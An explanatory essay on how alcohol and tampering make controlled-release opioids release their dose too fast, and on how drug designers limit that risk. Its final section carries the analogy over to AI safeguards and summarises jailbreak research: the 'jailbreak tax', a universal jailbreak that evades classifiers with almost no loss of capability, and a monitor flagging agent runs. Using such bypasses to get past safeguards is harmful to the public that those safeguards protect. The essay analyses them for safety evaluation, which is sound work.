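Patrick DeLuca of the University of Kentucky, a member of the FDA's committee, questioned whether the capsule had failed. Alcohol can speed up the absorption of some drugs from ordinary tablets, so perhaps it had helped the volunteers absorb hydromorphone. Meyer conceded that the trial could not fully settle this, because nobody had taken plain hydromorphone with alcohol for comparison. Hussain thought the explanation unlikely because alcohol helps drugs through the body's membranes only at very high concentrations and loses this effect when diluted with water.

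A later trial, which D'Souza and colleagues attribute to Gayatri Sathyan's team, tested the same drug in a different product, the osmotic tablet Exalgo. Its design closely followed the Palladone trial, with a fasting group and a fed group, naltrexone for protection, and 240 millilitres of drink at the same four alcohol strengths. Each volunteer took 16 milligrams of the drug.

According to the tablet's label, published by the FDA, the mean peak in the fasting group rose by 19 percent with the 4 percent drink, 35 percent with the 20 percent drink and 37 percent with the 40 percent drink. The largest rises in any one person were 73, 139 and 151 percent. Total exposure with the strongest drink was 5 percent higher in people who had fasted and 4 percent lower in people who had eaten, and neither difference was statistically significant.

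In the worst individual case, the osmotic tablet produced a peak about 2.5 times the normal one, compared with almost 16 times for Palladone. The timing is even stronger evidence that the tablet kept working. Half of the volunteers reached their peak only after 12 to 16 hours, with or without alcohol. A tablet that dumped its dose while the alcohol was still in the stomach would have produced a peak within the first few hours.

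One difference between the two trials favoured the osmotic tablet. Sathyan's volunteers drank their alcohol in orange juice and could take up to 30 minutes to finish it, to avoid vomiting. Slower drinking gives the stomach more time to dilute the alcohol and pass it on. But this can hardly explain the whole difference in results, since even the 20 percent drink, with half the alcohol of the 40 percent one, had nearly doubled Palladone's mean peak.

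The comparison also makes DeLuca's explanation less likely. If alcohol greatly increased the absorption of hydromorphone from any product, the osmotic tablet should have shown a larger effect. However, the tablet releases most of its drug after the alcohol has left the stomach, so the alcohol had little hydromorphone to act on, and the comparison does not rule the explanation out.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the results. Sathyan, Xu and colleagues (2007) give their employer as ALZA, which made the osmotic tablet, in *Pharmacokinetic profile of a 24-hour controlled-release OROS® formulation of hydromorphone*, an earlier study of the tablet with food. The finding that alcohol hardly affected the tablet suited ALZA, whereas Purdue lost a product because of its own trial, which makes the Palladone result easier to trust. FDA reviewers also examined the evidence on the osmotic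 tablet, and Rappaport reports that they too found no dose dumping with alcohol.

The FDA was still uneasy about how much drug each tablet held. Before approving Exalgo in 2010 at 8, 12 and 16 milligrams, it asked the company to drop a 32-milligram version. Rappaport cited the large quantity of hydromorphone in that tablet, the drug's potency and its appeal to people who abuse opioids. Resistance to alcohol did not remove these concerns, because crushing or chewing the tablet also speeds up release, as the label warns. A later label lists the 32-milligram tablet.

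### Avinza, Opana ER and Kadian

Three other opioid products had different combinations of laboratory and human evidence.

According to D'Souza and colleagues, the morphine capsule Avinza released its drug too fast in laboratory tests using fluid containing 20 or 40 percent alcohol, and faster at the higher concentration. The company did not follow up with a trial in people, but the laboratory result was enough for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about a potentially fatal overdose.

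In laboratory tests of Opana ER, an oxymorphone tablet, alcohol at 4, 20 and 40 percent did not cause rapid release. In people, the 40 percent drink raised total exposure by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant, and the weaker drinks did not change it. Yet this product also received a boxed warning. D'Souza and colleagues do not give the peak levels, which are a better sign of dose dumping than total exposure. Such a small change in total exposure would hardly justify a warning about fatal overdose, so the FDA was probably concerned about the peaks, in which case the laboratory test missed a real effect.

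In a trial of Kadian, another morphine capsule, volunteers took 100 milligrams with 40 percent alcohol, both fasting and after food. D'Souza and colleagues report, however, that the volunteers' morphine levels did not differ significantly from those with water. The Pink Sheet's *Generic Moderate-Release Formulations Are More “Rugged” In Dose Dumping Tests By FDA* reports that, before the trial, the FDA asked for broader alcohol warnings and the manufacturer, Alpharma, planned human studies to find out what the laboratory data meant for patients. Alpharma ran the trial itself and had a clear interest in the answer, but the result is plausible because the stomach dilutes alcohol, while a laboratory vessel keeps it at a fixed strength.

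Researchers also have to decide how large a rise counts as dose dumping, because the regulators' definition gives no threshold. In a trial of a hydrocodone capsule, 40 percent alcohol made the peak higher and earlier and raised total exposure. The investigators concluded that the capsule had not dumped its dose, but still advised against taking it with alcohol. The measured peaks, including the highest one, are more useful to doctors than the conclusion about whether dumping occurred.

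### Why the FDA did not rely on a warning

Palladone's label already warned against alcohol. BioCentury's *Purdue withdraws Palladone* (2005) reports that doctors had prescribed the drug to 11,500 patients, and that the FDA believed even the smallest capsule could cause serious or fatal harm. The agency announced the end of sales on July 13 in *Suspended Marketing of Palladone* (2005). It knew of no patient who had had a life-threatening reaction from drinking while taking the drug.

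That is only mildly reassuring, because the drug had been on sale for just half a year, and a doctor treating an overdose in someone who had been drinking might not suspect that the capsule was the cause. The FDA acted on the trial results without waiting for reports of deaths.

Meyer told the committee that a warning reduces a risk but doesn't remove it, and is suitable when the FDA can tolerate some patients drinking anyway. Surveys of people taking opioids for chronic back pain had found that many kept drinking, including some who knew they shouldn't. Meyer compared the problem to a tyre that bursts at 60 miles per hour. He said the manufacturer could point out that nobody is supposed to drive faster than 55, but that it makes more sense to build a better tyre.

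Some committee members disagreed. DeLuca thought that labels and better education were the right answer, and that companies should consider alcohol resistance but not be required to provide it. A formula changed to resist alcohol might be worse in other ways for the patients who needed the drug. Nozer Singpurwalla objected to redesigning a medicine for people who ignore medical advice, and asked what it would cost. Ken Morris, a pharmaceutical scientist at Purdue University, replied that failure had also been expensive, since the withdrawal had threatened the company's survival.

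The objections matter more for some drugs than for others, and Meyer's own plan allowed for this. A stomach-acid medicine that releases its dose too early may work poorly but will probably not endanger anyone. An HIV drug that does so might leave too little in the blood later on, and the virus could become resistant. With a heart-rhythm drug, a high peak in the blood level could harm a vulnerable patient. The FDA therefore ranked products by the harm that dose dumping could do and by the number and condition of the people taking them. If a risky product failed in the laboratory, the agency would generally add a warning at once and have the company run a human trial. If the trial confirmed the problem, the agency could restrict the drug's use or have the company withdraw and reformulate it.

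This plan may explain why the FDA treated Palladone more strictly than Avinza and Kadian. BioCentury's *Relatively worse* (2005) reported that the FDA had Palladone taken off the market but only asked the makers of the other two drugs for stronger warnings. Neither the agency nor the companies would explain why, and BioCentury guessed that the reason was the drugs' half-lives or release technologies. Under Meyer's plan, the kind of evidence also mattered, and Palladone had failed when tested in people, whereas the concern about Avinza and Kadian came from laboratory tests.

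Canada's regulator took a broader approach. Health Canada's *potentially fatal interaction between slow release opioid painkillers alcohol* (2005) asked every manufacturer of a slow-release opioid for data on how its drug interacted with alcohol. The agency expected companies without such data to carry out studies within six months.

Palladone remained approved after Purdue withdrew it. In April 2014 the FDA issued a revised label under the name of another company, Rhodes Pharmaceuticals, that included alcohol in the boxed warning. The new label does not mean that sales resumed.

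### Alcohol tests in the United States and Europe

Human trials like Purdue's are risky, and most drugs have no equivalent of naltrexone to protect the volunteers. Hussain therefore wanted companies to examine the design first and then test the product in the laboratory under worst-case conditions. The FDA had similarly begun requiring food studies because an earlier product's coating dissolved when a meal made the stomach less acidic.

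By 2017, when D'Souza and colleagues reviewed the rules, the FDA had finished its guidance on food but had published only a draft on alcohol. It recommended testing the product in dilute hydrochloric acid, which imitates an empty stomach, with 0, 5, 20 or 40 percent alcohol. It also asked for results in the fluid the company used for routine quality checks. Manufacturers of generic copies had to run the alcohol test if the FDA had requested it for the original drug. The European Medicines Agency asked for tests in the quality-check fluid with 0, 5, 10 and 20 percent alcohol.

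Testing with up to 20 percent alcohol, as in Europe, rather than 40 percent, as in the United States, could change whether some products pass. Walden and colleagues estimated that an empty stomach holds about 50 millilitres of fluid. Mixing that with 240 millilitres of a 40 percent drink gives an initial concentration of about 33 percent, well above the European limit. The European test would probably still have detected the problem with Palladone, because FDA laboratory data showed much faster release at 20 percent, and one committee member said the effect looked roughly the same as at 40. But it would have missed the twelve-hour hydromorphone capsule that released its drug faster only at 35 percent and above, although the predicted effect on patients was small.

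A test at a constant 40 percent alcohol is harsher than almost any conditions in a stomach. Walden and colleagues considered two hours of it to be about the most extreme exposure a patient could produce. As D'Souza and colleagues understood it, the FDA believed that a product unaffected across the whole range of concentrations carried little risk. This works as a screening rule if false alarms are acceptable. Kadian appears to have been a false alarm, while the Opana ER case suggests that the test can also miss a problem.

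FDA scientists published their own survey of products in 2010. D'Souza and colleagues give the score they used:

change in release = 100 × (D_A − D_N) / D_N

Here D_A is the percentage of the drug that has dissolved at a given time in the fluid with alcohol, and D_N is the percentage in the same fluid without alcohol. A score of 0 means no change, 100 means twice as much has dissolved, and a negative score means alcohol slowed the release. After 30 minutes in 40 percent alcohol, all the capsules had positive scores and most of the tablets had negative ones. Some scores were above 900, which means more than ten times as much of the drug had dissolved as without alcohol.

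Such a score can mislead a doctor about the danger unless the doctor also knows what fraction of the drug was released. At a score of 900, a product that normally releases 2 percent of its drug in half an hour has released 20 percent, but one that normally releases 10 percent has released all of it. Hussain made a related point about the FDA's usual method, which treats two release curves as similar if they differ by 10 percent or less. He preferred to judge what the difference would do to a patient.

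Hussain estimated that 1,500 to 2,000 controlled-release formulations were on the market, and the FDA hoped to predict which ones alcohol would affect. It asked the formulation scientist Mansoor Khan to classify products from their composition and design while its laboratories tested them separately. Hussain said the predictions were right for every product, apart from those Khan had classed as uncertain. But the agency had not managed to turn Khan's judgment into rules that other reviewers could apply. It also found that generics tended to resist alcohol better than the original brands.

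In a 2010 review of strong opioids, the European Medicines Agency decided that the benefits of most slow-release products still outweighed their risks. The exceptions were products that combined polymethacrylate, a polymer that controls release, with triethyl citrate, which keeps the polymer flexible. D'Souza and colleagues report that the agency wanted these products off the market until the companies had reformulated them to withstand alcohol. It also asked for consistent alcohol warnings on all the products it reviewed.

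A single ingredient is a less reliable guide to how a medicine will respond to alcohol. Palladone contained ammonio methacrylate, a polymer from the same family, and stearyl alcohol, a waxy substance. Both were also listed as ingredients of the OxyContin tablet that Walden and colleagues tested, yet alcohol had a negligible effect on that tablet over two hours. Manufacturing may account for the difference, since Hussain explained that pressing ingredients into a hard tablet leaves fewer pores for fluid to enter than packing them loosely into a capsule. In *Ethanol as a Modifier of Drug Toxicity in Humans*, Bukowska, Bukowski and Broncel (2026) conclude from the human trials that alcohol-induced dose dumping is not a general property of controlled-release medicines, and that results for one formulation should not be applied to another.

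## How do drug designers limit what one failure can release?

Drug designers can make a release mechanism harder to defeat by using alcohol-resistant materials or tamper-resistant tablets. They can also reduce the amount of drug that one failure can release, either by using a smaller load or by dividing the dose among pellets, provided the pellets don't all fail together. Two other designs keep the full amount of drug but change what happens when it comes out. One adds a sealed-in antagonist, a second drug that blocks the effect of the first. The other uses a prodrug, an inactive compound that the body has to convert into the active drug.

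### A smaller load

The UK still has a hydromorphone capsule that has a similar name to the withdrawn American one and holds less drug. emc's *Palladone SR capsules 8 mg*, a product page updated in January 2026, describes a capsule of pellets containing 8 milligrams. Each capsule works for 12 hours, so a patient who needs 16 milligrams a day takes two, 12 hours apart, instead of one once-daily capsule. If one of them released everything at once, half as much drug would come out as from the once-daily capsule. The FDA label for the American Palladone attributes a greater risk of overdose and death to the larger amount of drug in modified-release products.

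A large load also makes an overdose harder to treat. Palladone can keep releasing hydromorphone for up to 24 hours, and the antidote may wear off sooner, so the label calls for monitoring the patient for at least 24 to 48 hours.

The amount a patient swallows at one time matters most. Patients in Palladone's longer safety study took an average dose larger than the largest capsule held, so many of them must have taken several capsules together. An alcoholic drink would reach all of those capsules. Putting less drug in each capsule would not have helped these patients unless they also spread the capsules over the day.

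Splitting a day's drug into more doses has a drawback, because each extra dose is another chance for the release mechanism to fail. Suppose a patient needs 24 milligrams a day and the mechanism fails completely once in 1,000 doses. Over 1,000 days, a once-daily product fails about once and releases 24 milligrams. A twice-daily product fails about twice and releases 12 milligrams each time. If it takes 15 milligrams at once to harm this patient, the smaller dose prevents the harm. If 10 milligrams is enough, the patient suffers two harmful failures instead of one, although each is milder. Smaller doses are therefore most useful when they keep the amount released below the harmful level. For Palladone that level may have been very low, since the FDA believed that even the 12-milligram capsule could kill some patients.

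Patients also miss more doses when they have to take more of them. *Oral Modified Release Multiple-Unit Particulate Systems* cites a study of people with high blood pressure in which adherence to a three-times-a-day schedule was 59 percent. The review also repeats an estimate that missed or ignored medication causes about 125,000 deaths a year, but that figure covers every reason for not taking a medicine, of which dosing frequency is only one. In healthy volunteers, hydromorphone levels also fluctuated two to three times as much with ordinary tablets taken every six hours as with once-daily Palladone.

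### Many small pellets

In a capsule of pellets, each pellet holds a small part of the dose and has its own release mechanism. *How to Modify Drug Release in Paediatric Dosage Forms* lists a lower risk of dose dumping from a damaged coating among the advantages of this design.

Pellets also leave the stomach more gradually than a large tablet. Particles smaller than 2 millimetres can pass through the stomach's outlet even when it is closed, according to *Fixed-Dose Combination Formulations in Solid Oral Drug Therapy*. This makes drug levels more predictable across patients.

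*Challenges in the Oral Administration of Gastro-Resistant Formulations* says pellets reduce the risk of dose dumping, whereas *Comparative Evaluation of Pellet Cushioning Agents* says they can avoid it. Palladone is a clear counterexample to the stronger claim, because the withdrawn capsule was filled with pellets. All four strengths used the same pellet formulation, according to *Palladone Description* (2012), which reproduces an older US label.

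Every pellet therefore had the same alcohol-soluble ingredients, and a strong drink reached them all at about the same time. The mean peak rose more than fivefold, which the failure of a few pellets could not have caused. Stronger capsules contained more of the same pellets, so alcohol could release more drug from them.

Palladone was an extreme case, but other pellet products also responded to alcohol. In the FDA's laboratory survey, strong alcohol sped up early release from every capsule, most of which contained ordinary beads or pellets, according to D'Souza and colleagues. Dividing a dose among pellets therefore protects against faults that affect them one at a time, but not against a cause that affects them all at once.

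Pellets can still resist alcohol if they are made of a material that resists it. D'Souza and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which 40 percent alcohol only slightly increased the release of codeine from pellets containing only codeine and calcium stearate, a waxy solid. A designer could also fill a capsule with several kinds of pellet with chemically unrelated coatings, so that alcohol would open only some of them. The manufacturer would then have to develop and test each coating.

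Even one kind of pellet is harder to make than an ordinary tablet. Pressing pellets into tablets costs less than filling capsules, but *Development and Evaluation of a Novel Pellet-Based Tablet System* warns that the pressure can change the structure of the coatings and therefore how the drug is released. Manufacturers add cushioning ingredients to prevent this. The finished tablets also tend to be weaker than conventional ones.

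### Ingredients that withstand alcohol

Designers can defend against alcohol more directly by building the matrix from materials that alcohol does not readily dissolve. Sweeney, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Wax-Based Sustained-Release Felodipine Oral Dosage Forms Manufactured Using Hot-Melt Extrusion*, tried this with felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure. They mixed the drug with a wax and a filler, pushed the warm mixture through an extruder and ground the result into granules. They tested some granules loose and pressed others into tablets.

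One filler was lactose, which dissolves in water and leaves channels through which the drug escapes. It hardly dissolves in alcohol. Granules with 30 percent wax released about 70 percent of their felodipine over 24 hours. Alcohol at up to 20 percent made no significant difference, probably because fewer channels formed and the wax stayed largely intact. At 40 percent alcohol, the protection failed and nearly all the drug had come out by the end of the test. Sweeney and colleagues put the increase at almost twofold.

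The other filler was microcrystalline cellulose, which swells in water and breaks the tablet apart. Tablets with this filler and 40 percent wax released all their felodipine over 24 hours in alcohol-free fluid, but significantly less at every alcohol concentration. Alcohol appears to stop the cellulose from swelling. The tablets also took longer to break up as the alcohol concentration rose, which supports this explanation. A patient who drank alcohol with such a tablet would be safe from dose dumping, but might absorb too little of the drug to control blood pressure.

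Both results probably exaggerate what would happen in a patient. The alcohol stayed at full strength throughout the test, first in acid for two hours and then in a fluid imitating the intestine. The body dilutes and absorbs a real drink much sooner. The test also could not show whether the cellulose would start swelling normally once the alcohol had gone.

Wax can slow a drug's release too much, even without alcohol. When Sweeney and colleagues raised the wax content of the cellulose tablets to 60 percent, the tablets released only about 5 percent of their felodipine in 24 hours. Loose granules of the same mixture, 0.5 to 1 millimetre across, released nearly 90 percent. The tablet's slow release depended on its compact shape as well as its ingredients, so a patient who crushed it would get far more drug than one who swallowed it whole.

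Alcohol is only one possible trigger. Sweeney and colleagues point out that bile and fat-digesting enzymes may also break down the wax and speed up the release, but their tests included neither. A material chosen because it withstands alcohol could therefore still release the drug too quickly after a fatty meal.

### Gels that harden in alcohol

Some materials release a drug more slowly in alcohol because they form a tougher gel. In *High-Amylose Sodium Carboxymethyl Starch Matrices*, Nabais and Leclair (2014) made once-daily tablets containing the painkiller tramadol and a chemically modified starch. The starch is rich in amylose, a long-chain sugar polymer, and forms a gel when wet, as hypromellose does. The researchers compared their tablet with Tridural, a commercial tramadol tablet that uses a related starch called Contramid.

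In 40 percent alcohol, both tablets formed a denser gel and released tramadol more slowly than in fluids imitating the gut. Their release curves in alcohol were almost identical. Nabais and Leclair kept the tablets in alcohol for seven hours, well beyond the two hours that Walden and colleagues considered the most extreme exposure likely in a patient. Nabais and Leclair did not establish why the gel hardened. Tramadol may also dissolve differently in the two types of fluid, which could explain part of the slowdown.

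Results for other tramadol products make the choice of material look important. D'Souza and colleagues give the change in the amount released after four hours, compared with the same fluid without alcohol:

| Product | In 20% alcohol | In 40% alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Tridural tablet | 28% less | 21% less |
| Ultram ER tablet | 37% more | 214% more |
| T-long capsule | 74% more | 114% more |

The main release-controlling ingredients of Ultram ER and T-long dissolve in alcohol. Nabais and Leclair attribute Tridural's resistance to alcohol to a modified starch, while D'Souza and colleagues attribute it to a mixture that is four-fifths polyvinyl acetate, which alcohol does not dissolve. Tridural may contain both materials, so the starch may not be the only cause of its resistance. Nabais and Leclair's own tablet is better evidence for the starch, because it had no other release-controlling ingredient.

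Other gels behave less predictably. One study that D'Souza and colleagues review used a polyacrylic acid gel to hold hydrochlorothiazide, which dissolves better as the alcohol concentration rises. The gel still released the drug more slowly at every concentration from 10 to 50 percent except 30. In the FDA's survey, the tablets whose release increased sharply in alcohol contained hypromellose, the gel-forming polymer that had performed well in other laboratory tests.

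A gel that hardens turns a sudden release into a slow one, which is usually the safer way for a painkiller to fail. But a patient in pain might take another tablet because the first seemed not to work, and then absorb both. Another drawback is the tablet's size. The once-daily tablet with 100 milligrams of tramadol weighed 700 milligrams, and the 200-milligram version weighed 800. A heavier tablet would have released the drug more slowly, but Nabais and Leclair ruled it out because patients have to swallow it.

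### Tablets that resist tampering

Opioid manufacturers also want tablets that people cannot easily crush to get the whole dose at once. The same construction can help prevent alcohol from releasing the drug too quickly. In *Assessment of Alcohol-Induced Dose Dumping with a Hydrocodone Bitartrate Extended-Release Tablet*, Darwish, Bond and colleagues (2015) tested a tablet made with CIMA Abuse-Deterrence Technology, which is intended to withstand both tampering and alcohol. They gave 40 healthy adults 15 milligrams of the opioid hydrocodone on an empty stomach, once with water and once with each of three strengths of alcohol. The volunteers also took naltrexone to protect them from the opioid's effects.

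With the strongest drink, the average peak was only 14 percent higher than with water, and total exposure 17 percent higher. D'Souza and colleagues report similarly small changes for Remoxy, an abuse-resistant oxycodone capsule. Its peak rose by 10 percent with 40 percent alcohol and fell by 14 percent with 20 percent alcohol.

An ordinary extended-release hydrocodone capsule had produced a higher and earlier peak in drug levels when taken with 40 percent alcohol, so the tablet's construction probably accounts for much of its resistance. But the averages do not rule out a large rise in an occasional patient, as the wide spread of results in the Palladone trial showed. Darwish and colleagues saw more side effects as the alcohol got stronger, even though hydrocodone levels hardly changed. Naltrexone was blocking the opioid, so the alcohol itself probably caused many of them, and a resistant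 tablet cannot prevent those.

These tablets still contain the full dose, so if someone gets past their construction, all of it is available, as it would be from an ordinary extended-release tablet.

### A sealed-in antagonist

The morphine capsule Embeda contains pellets with a sealed core of naltrexone. If a patient swallows the pellets whole, the morphine comes out slowly and the naltrexone stays inside. Crushing them breaks the seal and releases both drugs, and the naltrexone then blocks some of the morphine's effect. Massachusetts's Drug Formulary Commission gives the ratio as 100 parts morphine to 4 parts naltrexone, so a capsule with 60 milligrams of morphine contains 2.4 milligrams of naltrexone.

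Alcohol can get past this protection. In a trial described by D'Souza and colleagues, healthy volunteers took a 60-milligram capsule with 240 millilitres of water or of 4, 20 or 40 percent alcohol, drinking the alcohol as four shots at five-minute intervals. The two weaker drinks made little difference. With the 40 percent drink, the average morphine peak doubled and came after four hours instead of nine, although total exposure changed little. Naltrexone levels did not change. The alcohol had sped up the release of morphine without opening the core, so the naltrexone wasn't there to block the extra morphine.

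The seal worked as designed, since it is supposed to break when crushed and hold under everything else. The antagonist therefore helps only against crushing and does nothing for someone who swallows several capsules whole.

The protection is incomplete even when the pellets are crushed. Embeda's label, reproduced by DrugCentral, warns that crushed or chewed pellets can release a potentially fatal dose of morphine. The naltrexone, which is meant to deter abuse, can also cause withdrawal in patients whose bodies are used to opioids and who chew the pellets by mistake. Pfizer's *FDA Approves Abuse Deterrent Labeling for EMBEDA* describes the expected benefit only as less abuse by swallowing or snorting the crushed pellets.

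Embeda's main advantage depended on a complicated pellet, and the capsule proved difficult to make. The FDA approved the drug in 2009, but the company recalled it in March 2011 because of stability problems connected with manufacturing. The FDA did not approve a corrected process until November 2013, so patients could not get the drug for more than two and a half years.

### Prodrugs

A prodrug moves the control of release from the tablet to the body. The best-known example is lisdexamfetamine, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It consists of the stimulant dexamfetamine joined to the amino acid lysine. The joined molecule has almost no stimulant effect. After the gut absorbs it, enzymes in red blood cells gradually cut off the lysine and free the dexamfetamine.

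The capsule needs no slow-release coating, and patients can open it and dissolve the contents in water. There is no release mechanism for alcohol or crushing to destroy, and neither breaks the bond between the two parts of the molecule. Injecting or snorting the drug does little to speed up its effect, because enzymes must still split each molecule.

A prodrug does not reduce the total amount of active drug the body receives. Dexamfetamine makes up about 30 percent of the weight of the salt in the capsule, so a 70-milligram capsule supplies roughly 21 milligrams. Over the range of prescribed doses, the level in the blood rises in proportion to the dose. Someone who takes five capsules will therefore get about five times as much dexamfetamine, though still gradually.

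This conversion can also go wrong. The liver turns part of each dose of codeine into morphine, and some people inherit an unusually active form of the enzyme responsible. They make more morphine than the doctor intended, and children have died after ordinary doses. Every molecule of a prodrug depends on the same enzymes, much as every Palladone pellet depended on the same ingredients.

Few existing medicines can easily be adapted to this design. Chemists need a place on the molecule where they can attach something that makes it inactive, and the body's enzymes have to remove the attachment at a useful speed. If they work too slowly, the patient gets too little active drug. The result is also a new compound, so the company has to test its safety and effectiveness instead of only showing that a new tablet releases an old drug properly.

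## When an AI safeguard or access control fails, how much capability becomes available?

When an AI safeguard fails, the amount of capability released depends on depth, the share of its normal performance that the model keeps, and on breadth, the share of the withheld tasks that the failure opens up. Roughly,

released fraction ≈ depth × breadth

If a jailbreak leaves the model at 90 percent of its normal performance (depth) but opens only one in twenty withheld tasks (breadth), it releases about 4.5 percent of the withheld capability. This estimate treats all tasks as equally dangerous, which they are not. Depth and breadth are still worth measuring separately because they behave differently. In question-and-answer tests, depth is close to 100 percent for the most capable models. Breadth ranges from a few borderline tasks to possibly almost everything the model can do.

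### The jailbreak tax

Researchers call the performance a model loses under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure directly, because only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon are any good. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making harmless subjects forbidden. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to make the models answer anyway, and marked the answers. Their formula is

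jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions the model gets right with no restrictions, and J is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Depth is 1 minus the tax. Leaving refusals out of J keeps the tax separate from the jailbreak's success rate.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI developer Anthropic, the team relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They reworded school mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking. They compared the results with those for the same problems reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions, so that strange wording could not explain a drop in accuracy.

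The most damaging jailbreak removed up to 92 percent of a model's accuracy in mathematics. In one test, a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 went from about 94 percent correct to about 8. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the largest loss was 26 percent. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Nikolić and colleagues also compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest about fifty times the size of the smallest, and found that the larger models lost just as much accuracy.

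Attackers can choose their jailbreak, and even in 2025 some jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of a model's answers. Developers could therefore take only limited comfort from knowing that attackers who broke through would often get poor answers.

### Stronger models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about capable models. The team, all from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking real products, including outsiders Anthropic pays to find weaknesses and testers at British and American government institutes.

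The models answered multiple-choice questions from five standard test sets, or benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, knowledge relevant to biological weapons, virology, laboratory protocols and the planning of DNA cloning. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the scores without a jailbreak.

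Averaging their published scores over the five benchmarks gives these results:

| Model | Correct without a jailbreak | Correct with a jailbreak | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6 at maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

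The last column is the average of the percentage losses on the five benchmarks, so it differs slightly from the percentage loss calculated from the other two columns. At maximum effort, the model reasons at much greater length before answering.

With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored almost as well as Opus 4.5 without one, and it beat Sonnet 4.5 without one on every benchmark. From the bottom of the range to the top, the normal score rises by 37 percent and the jailbroken score by 87 percent. In tablet terms, the drug load and the fraction released are both rising, so the amount that one failure can release grows faster than the load.

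Most of the remaining 7.7 percent comes from the cloning questions, where the score fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was 3.5 percent. The cloning scores are all consistent with a test of 33 questions, in which case 97.0 percent means 32 right answers. The team had also picked the best of ten attempts, so luck may have inflated the starting score and made the loss look larger than it was.

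For the weaker models, the percentages probably understate the loss, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. The weapons-related questions have four options each, so guessing gives 25 percent. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2 to 55.1 percent, a loss of 33 percent. Its margin above guessing fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47 percent. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. The gap in losses between weak and strong models is therefore wider than the table suggests.

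Zhu and colleagues found a partial explanation in transcripts from three of the models. A jailbreak can make a question hard to follow, and the weaker models often couldn't work out what the question was, so they failed before they reached the biology. A model's success at working out the question correlated strongly with its success at answering correctly (0.79). Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to reduce accuracy more.

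The loss also varied with the kind of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8 percent on the graduate-level science questions, which require the most reasoning, and 12.0 percent on the weapons-related questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in length and format.

The disagreement with the 2025 study may be smaller than it looks. The two teams used different jailbreaks and different models, and even the largest Llama 3.1 was older and weaker than Opus 4.6. They also scored the answers differently, because Zhu and colleagues counted every question, not just those the model answered. Capable models may only recently have begun to perform nearly as well when jailbroken as they normally do. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend continues, jailbreaks will reduce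 their performance even less.

### The attack that matters most

Anthropic's current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so an average over all of them gives equal weight to some that no attacker would use. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had these classifiers. Most almost never got through. A few got through 52 to 92 percent of the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third.

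One attack, a universal jailbreak, avoided this trade-off. It got past the classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time and reduced performance by less than 5 percent on each of the three models. On Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the loss was about 2 percent, a depth of 0.98.

A better classifier may not force attackers to accept worse answers. The team compared 135 versions of the attack that varied widely in how well they fooled the classifier. The more effective versions did not reduce performance any more than the others, with a correlation of −0.07. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the check used one model and one benchmark, and only six versions were in the group that fooled the classifier best.

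Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case (a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release) not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. That advice is sound even if their figures are somewhat off, because one easy and effective attack is enough to disprove the assumption.

Their study covers only one family of models, and its questions are harmless stand-ins for the requests that the jailbreaks were designed for. A model might answer a dangerous question less fully in ways that these tests don't reveal, and a good score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that it could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Anthropic employs the researchers and sells the models, but the result is awkward for the company, which makes a bias in its favour less likely.

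### Longer tasks

People also use models as agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with software tools. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 that does not refuse requests. The agent scored 58.6 percent without a jailbreak. With one, its score fell by 40 percent on average, to about 35 percent, though the drop ranged from 1.7 to 75.6 percent depending on the jailbreak. On the multiple-choice questions, the same model's score had fallen by only 8 to 15 percent.

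A skilled attacker could lose more or less than 40 percent of the agent's performance. With five of the jailbreaks, the agent followed the attack's instructions only part of the time, and a monitor on a real system would have flagged between a quarter and three quarters of each run. An attack that stayed hidden throughout might reduce performance more. But Zhu and colleagues adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, and someone who designed one for agents might lose less. The jailbreak that barely reduced performance on single questions reduced it much more here, which they attribute to how they adapted it.

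For now, long tasks seem to give some protection that short questions do not. Relying on this would be unwise, because short questions also gave substantial protection in weaker models, and that protection has largely disappeared in stronger ones.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Breadth is harder to measure because a tester would have to try one jailbreak on a large sample of everything the developer withholds. The best-documented case involves a model that Anthropic released in two forms on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict classifiers, which pass blocked requests to a weaker model.

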